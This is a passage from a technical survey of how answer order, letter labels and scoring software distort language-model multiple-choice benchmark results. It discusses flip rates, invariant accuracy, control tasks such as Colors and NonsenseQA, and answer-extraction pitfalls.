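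Low PPA is harder to interpret because a model can also change its answer when it lacks knowledge. If no option looks much better than the others, even a slight preference for one letter can decide the choice. *Adapting Qwen3 to Tajik from 0.6B to 8B* (Saidzoda, Abdusalomzoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered A on 95% of Tajik reading-comprehension questions and scored 23.1%. On English MMLU questions with the same layout and four letters, it chose its most frequent letter only 38% of the time and scored 41.5%. An evaluator who saw only the Tajik answers would have concluded that the model cannot use letters. The Tajik questions also include passages, so language may not be the only cause of the difference.

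Stronger models show a milder version of the same effect. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured the flip rate, the share of questions on which the chosen text changes at least once as the options rotate through the four positions. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 6.1% of the grade-school science questions in ARC-Challenge, where its accuracy was 95.8%, and on 20.3% of MMLU questions, where its accuracy was 81.8%. Both tests use lettered options, so the difference in flip rate probably reflects question difficulty more than the ability to match answers to letters.

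*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) confirmed the pattern on 41 versions of open models and 12 benchmarks. Flip rate and accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.95. Flips were also most common when the two most probable letters had similar probabilities. When a question that flips is compared with one that does not, the flipping question has the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Accuracy cannot explain all of this, because the figure was still 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order. Ok and colleagues caution that their data do not show that uncertainty causes the flips.

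However, a model may also flip on a question it can answer. One of their examples asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with heat, light, solar and electrical as the options. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so it chose a different text each time. But when heat stood beside B, C and D, it still received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, and almost all the rest went to the text beside A. The model evidently favoured heat for its content, but its preference for the letter A was slightly stronger.

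PPA counts a flip on the Tajik questions the same as a flip on the radiator question, although only the radiator case is clearly a format failure. If the evaluator can see the probabilities, averaging them over the answer orders helps distinguish the two. Measuring PPA on a control task also helps.

### Invariant accuracy

Invariant accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every order of the answer options. It gives no credit for stable wrong answers, but it is strict. If a model is right 97% of the time in each order and its errors are independent across orders, it gets all 24 orders right on only about 48% of questions (0.97²⁴). At 99% per order, it does so on 79%.

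Real errors are not independent, since they tend to fall on the same hard questions. If a model is wrong on the same 3% of questions in every order, its invariant accuracy is 97%. If each affected question is instead wrong in only one of its 24 orders, then 24 × 3% = 72% of questions contain an error and invariant accuracy is 28%. An average accuracy of 97% is compatible with any invariant accuracy between these two values, so invariant accuracy adds information about the model.

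Invariant accuracy also depends on the number of options. With three options there are six orders, and a model that answers each order independently with 97% accuracy would get 83% of questions right in every order, compared with 48% for four options. Invariant accuracies from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not directly comparable. For four options, 25% is not a sensible baseline either, because a model that guesses at random will almost never be right in all 24 orders.

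If the options in each question are put in the worst order for a model, its accuracy falls to its invariant accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly in every order. *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) reported that such reordering sometimes pushed accuracy below chance, but a model that guessed at random would also score below chance on this test. *FREAK* (2026), a benchmark on images, put three of its four options through all six orders and left the fourth in place. For every model, the share of questions answered correctly in all six orders was well below average accuracy.

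A more lenient rule counts a question as correct if the answer text the model chooses most often is the right one. The planet question above passes under this rule but fails under invariant accuracy. A failure under invariant accuracy does not identify the cause, because a model fails whether it lacks the answer or knows it but avoids the letter C.

### Cheaper tests

Testing every order of a four-option question means running it 24 times. A ten-option MMLU-Pro question has 3,628,800 orders, so testing them all is impractical. Evaluators often test only the rotations, of which a question with N options has N. For four options, these are ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, which place each answer text beside each letter exactly once.

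Rotations miss some flips. For models that Ok and colleagues ran through all 24 orders, the average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over the full set. The two measures ranked the results almost identically (correlation 0.997), so rotations are good enough for comparing models. But they cannot establish that a model's answer to a particular question is stable, because about one in ten of the questions that were stable under rotation flipped in another balanced set of four orders.

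It's cheaper still to count how often a model chooses each letter over a whole benchmark, but these totals can hide large differences. If a model keeps one text through all four rotations, its answers land once on each letter, so only questions that flip can make the totals uneven. Consider two models:

- One flips on 20% of questions, and on those it chooses A 55% of the time. Its total share of A is 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 55% = 31%.
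- The other flips on 80% of questions, and on those it chooses A 32.5% of the time. Its total share of A is 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 32.5% = 31%.

If the remaining answers are spread evenly over B, C and D, the two models have identical totals for all four letters, yet the second flips four times as often. Ok and colleagues prove in general that, with balanced orders, the standard deviation of the letter shares equals the flip rate times the same standard deviation computed on only the flipping questions. They recommend reporting these two factors separately, along with accuracy.

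Stable total scores across reshuffled versions of a benchmark are useful for ranking models, but they aren't evidence of symbol binding, the ability to match answers to letters. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, turned a set of school mathematics problems into four-option questions and made ten versions with different orders and wrong options. A model's score typically varied by only about one point between versions. But in a separate test on 1,000 such questions, BLOOM 7B and Pythia 6.9B answered only B or C. A model that always answers B will score about 25% on every version if the correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters.

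Evaluators who have the answer key can control which letters are correct. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) made four versions of MMLU, in each of which one letter is never correct. A model's score is its worst result on the four, so a model that always answers A scores 0%, while random guessing still gives 25%. GPT-2 scored 0.7% on the version where A was never correct and 32% to 34% on the other three, so it was answering A almost regardless of the question. Mistral scored 27.3% when A was never correct and 51.2% when D was never correct.

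None of these tests shows whether a model prefers the letter A or the first position, because A always comes first. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues changed the order of the letters and used the word "choice" as the text of every option. All five models still gave A the highest average probability. This preference did not always affect performance on real questions, and the accuracy of the two LLaMA models depended little on which letter was correct.

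Evaluators can also replace the letters with other symbols. *ABCD*, which introduced a diagnostic set called NonsenseQA, found that uniform sets of labels gave steadier results than mixed ones. The symbols may have their own associations, so a model that struggles with one set of labels won't necessarily struggle with another.

### Position and letter bias in 2026

Position bias is still strong in small models but has become much weaker in large ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times, putting every correct answer at A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives the difference between each model's highest and lowest accuracy across the four runs, in percentage points. None of the models used thinking mode, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers.

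| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five examples | Step by step | Step by step, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Worked examples could widen it, and Li and colleagues suggest that an uneven spread of correct letters in the examples may be one reason. Some large gaps remained in other languages even with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 points in Arabic, while DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages tested.

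Li and colleagues call thinking models nearly immune to position bias. But their measure only detects changes in accuracy that depend on the letter, and flips in opposite directions can cancel out. In Hanna and Feng's results, the spread of Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy across the four letters fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points with reasoning, but the model still flipped on 53% of MMLU questions, compared with 55% before. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) points out that a model that ignores option order cannot have a position bias, but the converse isn't always true.

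Newer closed models may also give different answers to the same prompt. Ok and colleagues therefore gave three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotated orders, and repeated one order. GPT-6.1 Sol gave different answers on 1.7% of questions when the order was repeated and on 1.6% when it changed. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2% and 6.7%. Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers detectably more often when the order changed (21.0%) than when it was repeated (16.8%). None of the three had a detectable preference for a position.

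Most of the instability in these models is therefore unrelated to the letters. GPT-6 Luna's flip rate over the four rotations was 34.2%, which an evaluator might easily mistake for poor symbol binding. Anyone measuring PPA on such a model needs to repeat some prompts unchanged and compare the results.

### Repairs

An evaluator can reduce the effect of option order without retraining the model. One method, PriDe, estimates the model's preference for each letter on a small sample of questions, then divides the probabilities on the remaining questions by that preference. Another method presents each question's options in a given order and in reverse, multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option's text, and picks the option with the largest product. Ok and colleagues compared the two methods on benchmarks with at least three options.

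| Repair | Accuracy gap between letters (points) | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in stable wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | | | | |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe narrowed the accuracy gap but hardly changed the number of flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed many more flips, and the models settled on the right answer for about 61% of the questions on which they stopped flipping. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the models often had useful knowledge about questions on which they flipped. They settled on a wrong answer for the other 39%, and in most of those cases the model had already chosen the text of that answer more often than any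 other.

Evaluators can also take a majority vote over all the orders. This gives one answer per question, so the repaired system's PPA is always 100% and no longer provides information about the model.

Hanna and Feng separated choosing an answer from choosing a letter. The model first answered without seeing the options, and a language model then matched that answer to one of them, so the order of the options could affect only the matching. For GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, this cut the flip rate from 20.3% to about 12.6% with no significant change in accuracy. Some of the remaining flips may occur because the free answer fits no option or fits several, so they are not necessarily all evidence of poor matching. The method did not help Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 5.8 points of accuracy and flipped about as often as before.

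Developers can instead train the skill directly. But Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* that ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not remove the preference for certain letters. After such training, LLaMA-2-7B scored 54.6% on MMLU, but 65.7% when every correct answer was at A and 45.6% when every correct answer was at B.

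The method trains the model to produce the correct letter and its text. It also pairs a wrong option's text with a random letter and trains the model to make that pairing less probable. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on letters alone. In the table, letter bias is the average change in accuracy when all the correct answers move to one letter.

| Model on MMLU | Letter bias (points) | PPA | Accuracy |
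|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, letters only | 7.7 | 78.9% | 54.6% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, symbol-binding training | 2.7 | 80.8% | 55.0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, letters only | 3.8 | 80.5% | 59.2% |
| LLaMA-2-13B, symbol-binding training | 3.0 | 81.0% | 60.0% |

Xue and colleagues conclude that weak symbol binding causes letter bias, because PPA usually rose when the bias fell. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a strong bias lowers PPA whatever its cause. A model that favours one letter has to choose a different answer text when the options are reordered. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the training removed about two thirds of the letter bias but raised PPA by only 1.9 points, so letter preference was probably a minor reason for the model's inconsistent answers. The model's accuracy was 55%, so much of the remaining inconsistency may have come from uncertainty about the answers themselves.

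## Testing the format with questions that need no knowledge

PPA can be low because a model has trouble with letters or because it does not know the answers. A control task rules out the second cause by keeping the benchmark's format but asking only questions that every tested model can already answer. Most errors on the control task must then come from the format.

### Finding a given word among four

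In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used a control task to explain an odd pattern in the MMLU scores of Chinchilla, a family of language models from Google DeepMind. They scored three model sizes by answer letter and by answer text, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Parameters | MMLU accuracy by letter | MMLU accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
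| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored at chance when answering by letter but 7 points above chance when answering by text. It had apparently learned some of the material but could not show it through letters. To test this directly, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that only require matching a given word or word fragment to one of the options. In one question, the fragment is "concent" and the options are "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand". The model has to give the letter of the option that repeats the fragment.

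Only the largest model beat chance. The two smaller ones would have scored about 25% whether they always answered A, guessed evenly or put most of their probability on words that are not letters. Lieberum and colleagues could separate these cases because they also measured the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct letter. A model that divides its probability evenly among the four letters has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. A model that puts 97% on A and 1% on each of the others has a loss of about 3.5, and one that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4.

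The smaller models' loss matched that of an even split of probability among the four letters. They had learned to answer with A, B, C or D, but not which letter was correct. They had no strong preference for any letter, although a mild one could have gone unnoticed, since putting 40% on A and 20% on each of the others raises the loss only slightly, to 1.44.

The 7-billion-parameter model's score of 26% by letter is therefore no evidence about what it knew. Its score of 32% by text is a better guide, and does not suggest much hidden knowledge.

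Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appeared only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network. Results from later models support this. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which is smaller than the Chinchilla model that failed, scored well above chance on all three lettered tests that Wiegreffe and colleagues gave it.

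The skill can also be specific to one kind of label, so a model that passes a control with lettered options may still fail a benchmark with numbered ones. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla did poorly on MMLU when Lieberum and colleagues labelled the options 1 to 4, even though they reworded the prompt to ask for a number and accepted "one" as well as "1".

### The Colors task

Wiegreffe and colleagues' question about the colour of corn is part of a larger test called Colors, which has 105 test items plus three worked examples. Each item states the answer, and the wrong options are three colours drawn at random from the ten in the dataset. Every item appears with the correct colour in each of the four positions and with each of three symbol sets (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4), giving 12 prompts per item and 1,260 in all.

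A model that always picks the same symbol scores 25% after averaging over the four positions. Wiegreffe and colleagues then report the lowest of the three averages, so a model cannot pass by handling only the familiar letters.

They also gave the models the same questions without any options and took the first word of the reply as the answer. Every model got every colour right, so errors on the multiple-choice version of Colors must come from the options and their symbols, not from a failure to understand the question.

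Many of the models had perfect or nearly perfect scores on Colors but much lower scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short text. Wiegreffe and colleagues attribute the errors on those two benchmarks to the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a model answers all 105 Colors items correctly but scores 45% on MMLU. If the Colors items are independent, the model's true error rate on such items is very likely below 3%. Correcting for format would then hardly change the estimate of what the model knows, which suggests that its low MMLU score is due to the content of the questions.

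If another model scores 30% on Colors and 28% on MMLU, trouble with the format is enough to explain its MMLU score, because 30% is within the range of guessing on 105 items. The model may or may not have the knowledge that MMLU tests. If a model scored badly on Colors and well on MMLU, the first things to suspect would be a mistake in the control prompts or memorised answers to the MMLU questions.

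Wong and colleagues later changed the items to the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" because a model may remember that bananas are yellow without using the sentence in the prompt. The change makes little difference for a plain format check, since a model that remembers the color still has to find the letter for yellow. It matters more to researchers who want to know where inside a model the answer comes from.

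### When a model learns the format

Wiegreffe and colleagues ran Colors on copies of Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, saved at different points in its training. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The final copy was saved at about 652,000 steps, so the model learned the format roughly an eighth of the way through training. Some copies that did well on Colors still did badly on the harder benchmarks.

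A developer who tracks only MMLU scores by letter could mistake this kind of change for a sudden gain in knowledge.

The skill kept developing after accuracy levelled off. At 100,000 and 200,000 steps, Olmo ranked the correct symbol first, but only by a small margin. Further training widened the margin until the correct symbol had a high probability and the others had little. Letter scoring gives the same credit whatever the margin, so it would not show this improvement.

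Even the final model had smaller margins on harder benchmarks, including on questions it answered correctly. A slight preference for one letter could therefore change its answer to a hard MMLU question but not to a Colors question. The control would then overstate how reliably the model handles letters on MMLU.

Developers can also teach the format deliberately. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model called MANCELLE-3B. Earlier versions answered multiple-choice questions with a paragraph that contained the right answer in words, even when the prompt asked for just a letter. Castillo and colleagues added training items that need no knowledge. One item lists four sentences, each followed by a label such as "=B", and asks which label marks the sentence "He feels good without Rupert."

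The original problem has been described as one of binding answers to letters. But if a model writes a paragraph containing the right answer instead of a letter, that shows only that it did not reply in the requested form. It might still have been able to match the answer to its letter. The new items give practice in both skills, because the model has to find the label and write nothing else. If an evaluator later uses similar items as a control, the model will already have practised that kind of item, so a different layout would be a fairer test.

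### How a model chooses an option and finds its letter

Several groups have looked inside models to see how they choose an answer letter. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Lieberum and colleagues studied the largest Chinchilla model, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each, and found that 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, supplied 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter.

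They checked this with activation patching, which involves saving the output of chosen components while the model answers one question, then inserting it while the model answers another question with a different correct letter. If the model now gives the first question's letter, those components carry the information that decides the answer. Inserting the output of all 45 components changed most of the answers to the first question's letter.

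Lieberum and colleagues call some of the 32 heads "correct letter heads". At the last token before the answer, these heads pick out the letter of the right option and make it more probable. They depend on other heads, called content gatherers, which bring information from the text of the right option to that token. Others of the 32 attend mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.

The model probably chooses an option before it chooses a letter, because it processes text from left to right and reaches the letter B before option B's text. Its activations at that letter therefore can't show whether option B is right, and a correct letter head needs to get that information from somewhere else. This fits the finding of Wong and colleagues, described earlier, that a model selects an option at the end of the list and attaches the letter later.

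Wong and colleagues also tested whether the early signal controls the answer. They took the part of the activations that their probes had read and swapped in the same part from a run with a different answer. The swap had almost no effect on the letter the model gave when made at the end of the option list, but a large effect when made at the last token before the answer. The probes can read the chosen option early, but these experiments do not show that the model relies on it in the form the probes detect.

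Unfamiliar symbols seem to add a step. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B reached its answer at layer 24 of 32 when the options were labeled A to D. With Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only at layer 29. The researchers suggest that this late switch could explain why some models perform poorly with unusual labels.

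These studies help justify control tasks, which are useful only if they require the same skill as the benchmark. Behaviour alone cannot establish that. Lieberum and colleagues found that largely the same components were involved in answering their word-matching questions and MMLU. In the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, the important layers were mostly the same for Colors, HellaSwag and MMLU. But a shared mechanism may still be less reliable on harder questions, as the smaller margins in Olmo show.

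Internal measurements can also show, on the benchmark itself, that a model identified the right option but answered with the wrong letter. In *Listening to the Wise Few*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024) looked for single attention heads that pick the right option. A head compares the last token of the prompt with earlier tokens, and they scored each option by how strongly the last token matched the end of that option. For each benchmark, they chose the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows the results for the base version of LLaMA 3.1 8B without worked examples.

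| Benchmark | Model's own answer | Best single head |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.7% | 84.2% |
| HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| HaluDialogue (dialogue) | 51.5% | 56.1% |

When Tulchinskii and colleagues switched off all the heads of this kind, accuracy fell almost to chance, so the model depends on them. On HellaSwag, the model seems to have had the right option available far more often than it gave the right letter.

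The comparison somewhat favours the heads. Choosing the best head required the correct answers to 500 questions, and the model was never shown those answers. The prompts contained no instructions, and every question had two extra options, "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct. A model that chose "I don't know" when it was unsure would therefore have lost points. Adding worked examples to the prompt also recovered some of the same accuracy without access to the model's internals. For the base version of LLaMA 3 70B, the best head was less accurate on MMLU than the model's own answers (74.5% compared with 75.3%).

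### Questions with no right answer

A test's format can also let a model score points on questions whose answers it does not know. *ABCD* tests for this with NonsenseQA, a diagnostic set of 1,000 questions. Each question is a string of 5 to 20 random words with four options of one to six random words, and the correct option is chosen at random. Knowledge cannot help, so a model should score about 25%.

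The prompt also included five worked examples of the same kind. In each run, the correct option was in the same position, such as C, in all five examples and the test question.

*ABCD* reports results on this test for thirteen open models. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B averaged slightly more than 95% over the runs, and Nemotron-3-Nano reached 96% in its best run. Ministral-3-8B had the lowest average, at 40%.

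The models could use three cues: the letters of the example answers, the position of the correct option, and the natural order of the labels. GPT-OSS's written reasoning explicitly referred to the example answers. Qwen3-8B's did not, but the model still averaged 67%. Gemma-3-27B made less use of the pattern and averaged 44%.

*ABCD* then removed some of the cues by replacing the letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the chosen option. A text-similarity model matched each answer to the listed options. Asking for the text reduced the scores more than removing the letters did. With both changes, seven of the 13 models averaged 31% or less. GPT-OSS still averaged 54% and Nemotron-Cascade 49%, perhaps because the correct option stayed in the same position as in the examples.

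The results published in *ABCD* are inconsistent. The text describes scores of about 25% for all models when the correct options were in random positions, but the detailed table lists 34% to 99% for the original order. Scores that high can't come from a random answer key, on which every strategy has an expected score of at most 25%. The table's averages also fit four runs, one for each position, so the column probably shows one of those runs under the wrong heading.

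Following the examples can be reasonable when a question offers nothing else to go on, and a person might do the same. But the same behavior could raise scores on real benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Nemotron-3-Nano scored 64% with the original order of options and averaged 89% when the correct option had the same position in the examples and the test question. GPT-OSS rose from 74% to 84%.

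But the same kind of change lowered Nemotron-3-Nano's MMLU-Pro score by about 7 points. A high score on NonsenseQA therefore shows that a model can exploit the pattern, but not how much the pattern would help it on another test. Most benchmarks also vary the position of the correct answer, which leaves less of a pattern to follow.

For this reason, high benchmark scores and NonsenseQA scores both need a format check. The table shows the expected scores of four simple kinds of model, averaged over the positions of the correct answer. In Colors, the three examples have different correct letters, so copying a letter from them does not help.

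| What the model does | Colors | NonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the right letter if it knows the answer, otherwise guesses at random | 100% | 25% |
| Finds the right letter if it knows the answer, otherwise follows the examples | 100% | 100% |
| Always copies a letter from the examples | 25% | 100% |
| Always guesses at random | 25% | 25% |

A model that guesses at random on every question gets an ideal score on NonsenseQA. The smaller Chinchilla models could not tell which letter was right even when the question contained the answer, yet they might have looked free of bias on this test. A score near 25% is a good sign only if the model also passes a control such as Colors.

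The code released with *ABCD* generates new questions instead of using a fixed set. If the set were fixed, developers could train a model on the published questions and hide the habit the test is meant to expose.

### Long, similar and reworded options

The options in Colors are single words with clearly different meanings, so a model that can find the letter for "yellow" may have more trouble with whole sentences or pieces of code. Tulchinskii and colleagues found some evidence that longer options matter. They also chose heads using 2,500 word-matching questions like those written for Chinchilla. These heads worked well on MMLU and CosmosQA but were worse on HellaSwag and HaluDialogue than heads chosen on those benchmarks. They think this is because the latter two have longer options and require deeper reasoning or a sense of how a dialogue fits together.

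Colors and the Chinchilla questions are also easy because the right option repeats a word from the question, so a model could pass by matching identical words. On a benchmark, it usually has to work out an answer and match it to an option with different wording. Wong and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own colour questions, where an internal signal might show only that a word had appeared before. They therefore trained a probe to recognise correct options in school science questions. The probe also separated right from wrong colours perfectly in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the model was not just detecting repeated words.

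A perfect score on Colors also does not show that a model can keep nearly identical options apart while it looks for the right letter. For example, four pieces of code might differ only in whether a comparison uses <, <=, > or >=. Confusing them would be a format failure only if the benchmark is not meant to measure close reading of code.

An evaluator can make the control more realistic by quoting one of the benchmark's own options and asking for its letter, much as Castillo and colleagues did in their training items. The options then keep their original lengths and similarities. If a model fails this test, its benchmark errors may come from the format, even if it did perfectly on Colors. A model that passes has still only matched a quotation to a letter, without first having to read a long question and work out the answer.

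## Checking how answers are read and scored

A model that can match answers to letters may still lose points because of the evaluator's software. The software places each question in a prompt template, stops the reply at a set length, extracts an answer and compares it with the key. Any of these steps can cause a right answer to be marked wrong. The table shows how this could happen to a model that knows 1,224 divided by 9 is 136, which is option B.

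| Step | The model's reply | Why the software gives no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Would have begun "The quotient is" | It reads a letter off the first token, where the model was not going to put one |
| Output limit | "To divide 1,224 by 9, first" | It stops the reply before the answer |
| Extraction rule | "136, because 9 × 136 = 1,224" | It takes the last number, 1,224 |
| Scoring rule | "B." | It accepts only "B", without the full stop |

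An evaluator can check any of these steps by changing it while keeping the model and the questions the same. If the score changes a lot, the model's knowledge cannot explain the change.

### One model, two MMLU scores

For one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-14B answered the same 1,000 MMLU questions under four set-ups.

| Prompt | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no worked examples | Extract the letter from a written reply | 77.20% |
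| Chat template, five worked examples | Extract the letter from a written reply | 75.20% |
| Plain text, five worked examples | Compare the probabilities of the letters | 75.80% |
| Chat template | Compare the probabilities of the letters at the first position | 21.10% |

The collapse came from combining a chat template with letter scoring. A chat template adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. The scoring software looked for a letter at the very start of the reply, but after the chat template the model did not reliably start with one. Neither the template nor letter scoring caused the collapse alone, since the model did well with the template when it could write a reply, and letter scoring worked with a plain prompt.

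The gap between letter scoring behind a chat template and reading a written reply was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B. The experiments did not establish why the gap varies, and evaluators cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. The gap could easily reverse a ranking. Mistral-7B scored 51.0% on MMLU in another of the book's experiments, so the faulty set-up would probably have placed it far above Qwen3-14B.

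Smaller changes to the prompt can also affect scores. With Qwen3-8B, five orders of the same five worked examples gave MMLU scores from 35.8% to 69.8%.

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied only the labels and punctuation of the answer options. They tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 option formats such as "A." or "(a)", and rotated the options to cancel order effects. In the most extreme comparison, LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first place, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points.

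They trace part of the problem to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket and the letter after it into one token. The prompt then never contains "A" as a separate token, although the model has to output "A" as one. Models with such tokenizers often lost accuracy on these formats. Gemma-3, whose tokenizer always kept the letter separate, varied least in accuracy.

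### Replies that stop before the answer

Evaluators limit the length of replies to save time and money. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also tests this limit, using Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set.

| Limit (tokens) | Replies that reached the limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
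| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

Quadrupling the limit again, to 4,096 tokens, changed only seven answers. A limit of 1,024 was therefore high enough for this model and these problems, but not necessarily for others. When Qwen3-8B ran in thinking mode with a 256-token total limit, it used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

The share of replies that reach the token limit is a useful warning, but it overstates how many answers are missing. With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of replies finished, yet 51.55% earned credit, so more than a tenth of all replies must have given the right answer before the software cut them off.

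In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) recorded separately whether a reply contained an answer that the software could read and whether that answer was correct. They collected 2,550 replies from three Qwen and two DeepSeek models on 150 problems from the MATH dataset and 150 science questions from ARC-Challenge. Every ARC reply contained a readable answer, but not every MATH reply did.

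| Models and limit on MATH | Replies | Cut off without an answer | Finished without a readable answer | Readable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2,048 tokens | 450 | 49 | 3 | 398 |
| DeepSeek, 2,048 tokens | 300 | 5 | 2 | 293 |
| DeepSeek, 8,192 tokens | 300 | 0 | 1 | 299 |

With the longer limit, DeepSeek finished all five replies that had stopped too early. Three of the answers were right and two were wrong, so a reply that stops before giving an answer would not always have been correct. DeepSeek's overall accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.7%, a difference small enough to be chance. Yang and Hou did not run Qwen on MATH with the longer limit, so it is unknown how many of its 49 unfinished replies would have been correct.

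### Counting replies without an answer

Benchmarks usually count a missing answer as wrong. By that rule, Qwen scored 82.9% on MATH (373 of 450 problems) and DeepSeek scored 75.0% (225 of 300). If we leave out the replies without a readable answer, Qwen's accuracy rises to 93.7% (373 of 398) and DeepSeek's to 76.8% (225 of 293). Qwen's lead grows from 8 percentage points to 17.

The first figure is better for judging a model in use, because a user who receives no answer has gained nothing. The second is more informative about what the model can solve, but it probably overstates Qwen's ability, because long replies tend to come from hard problems. Reporting a range avoids having to choose between them. Qwen's accuracy is 82.9% if none of its 52 missing answers would have been right and 94.4% if all of them would have been. DeepSeek's range is 75.0% to 77.3%.

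Researchers can also report the share of unreadable replies alongside accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a study of whether models can carry out long series of simple steps. The prompt listed words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. It had to put the total, and nothing else, between two answer tags.

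Sinha and colleagues counted an answer as a format failure if the tags were missing or did not contain a whole number. The format-failure fraction was around 0.1 overall, and they concluded that format was not the main source of error. Qwen3-8B failed more often because it wrote its working inside the tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90". The researchers had forbidden written working, so they counted this as an error. A researcher testing only whether the model could add would have counted it as correct.

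A format-failure fraction needs to be compared with the error rate. If a model gets 60% of all answers wrong and 10% of all answers are unreadable, format accounts for a sixth of its errors. If it gets 12% wrong, the same 10% accounts for most of its errors. The fraction can also rise for reasons other than a failure to follow instructions. In one of the longer tests, it reached 1.0 for Gemma3-12B because the conversation had filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process.

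Rosenthal and colleagues report nearly the complement of this fraction. Their measure, coverage, is the share of replies that exactly match one of the allowed labels. The measure is strict, since "A." does not match "A". Coverage was close to 100% for most models, but LLaVA-1.5's fell to 56% on one dataset when the labels were lowercase letters.

Low coverage is a clear sign of format trouble, but high coverage does not rule it out. Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost always replied with a valid label that the software could read, yet its accuracy on one dataset ranged from 72.65% to 81.71% because the format affected which label it chose.

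### Errors in finding the answer

The three extraction rules compared earlier gave very different scores for the same replies, but the scores alone do not show which rule extracts the answers a person would.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared extraction methods with human readers. Four people read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to questions from a corrected version of MMLU, and noted which option, if any, each reply gave. The table shows how well three methods agreed with the readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The extraction model is xFinder-Llama, a language model trained to find the chosen option in a reply. The last column gives the share of replies to the full set of questions in which the text patterns found no answer.

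| Prompt | Text patterns | Letter scoring | Extraction model | No pattern matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions on format | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 5.5% |
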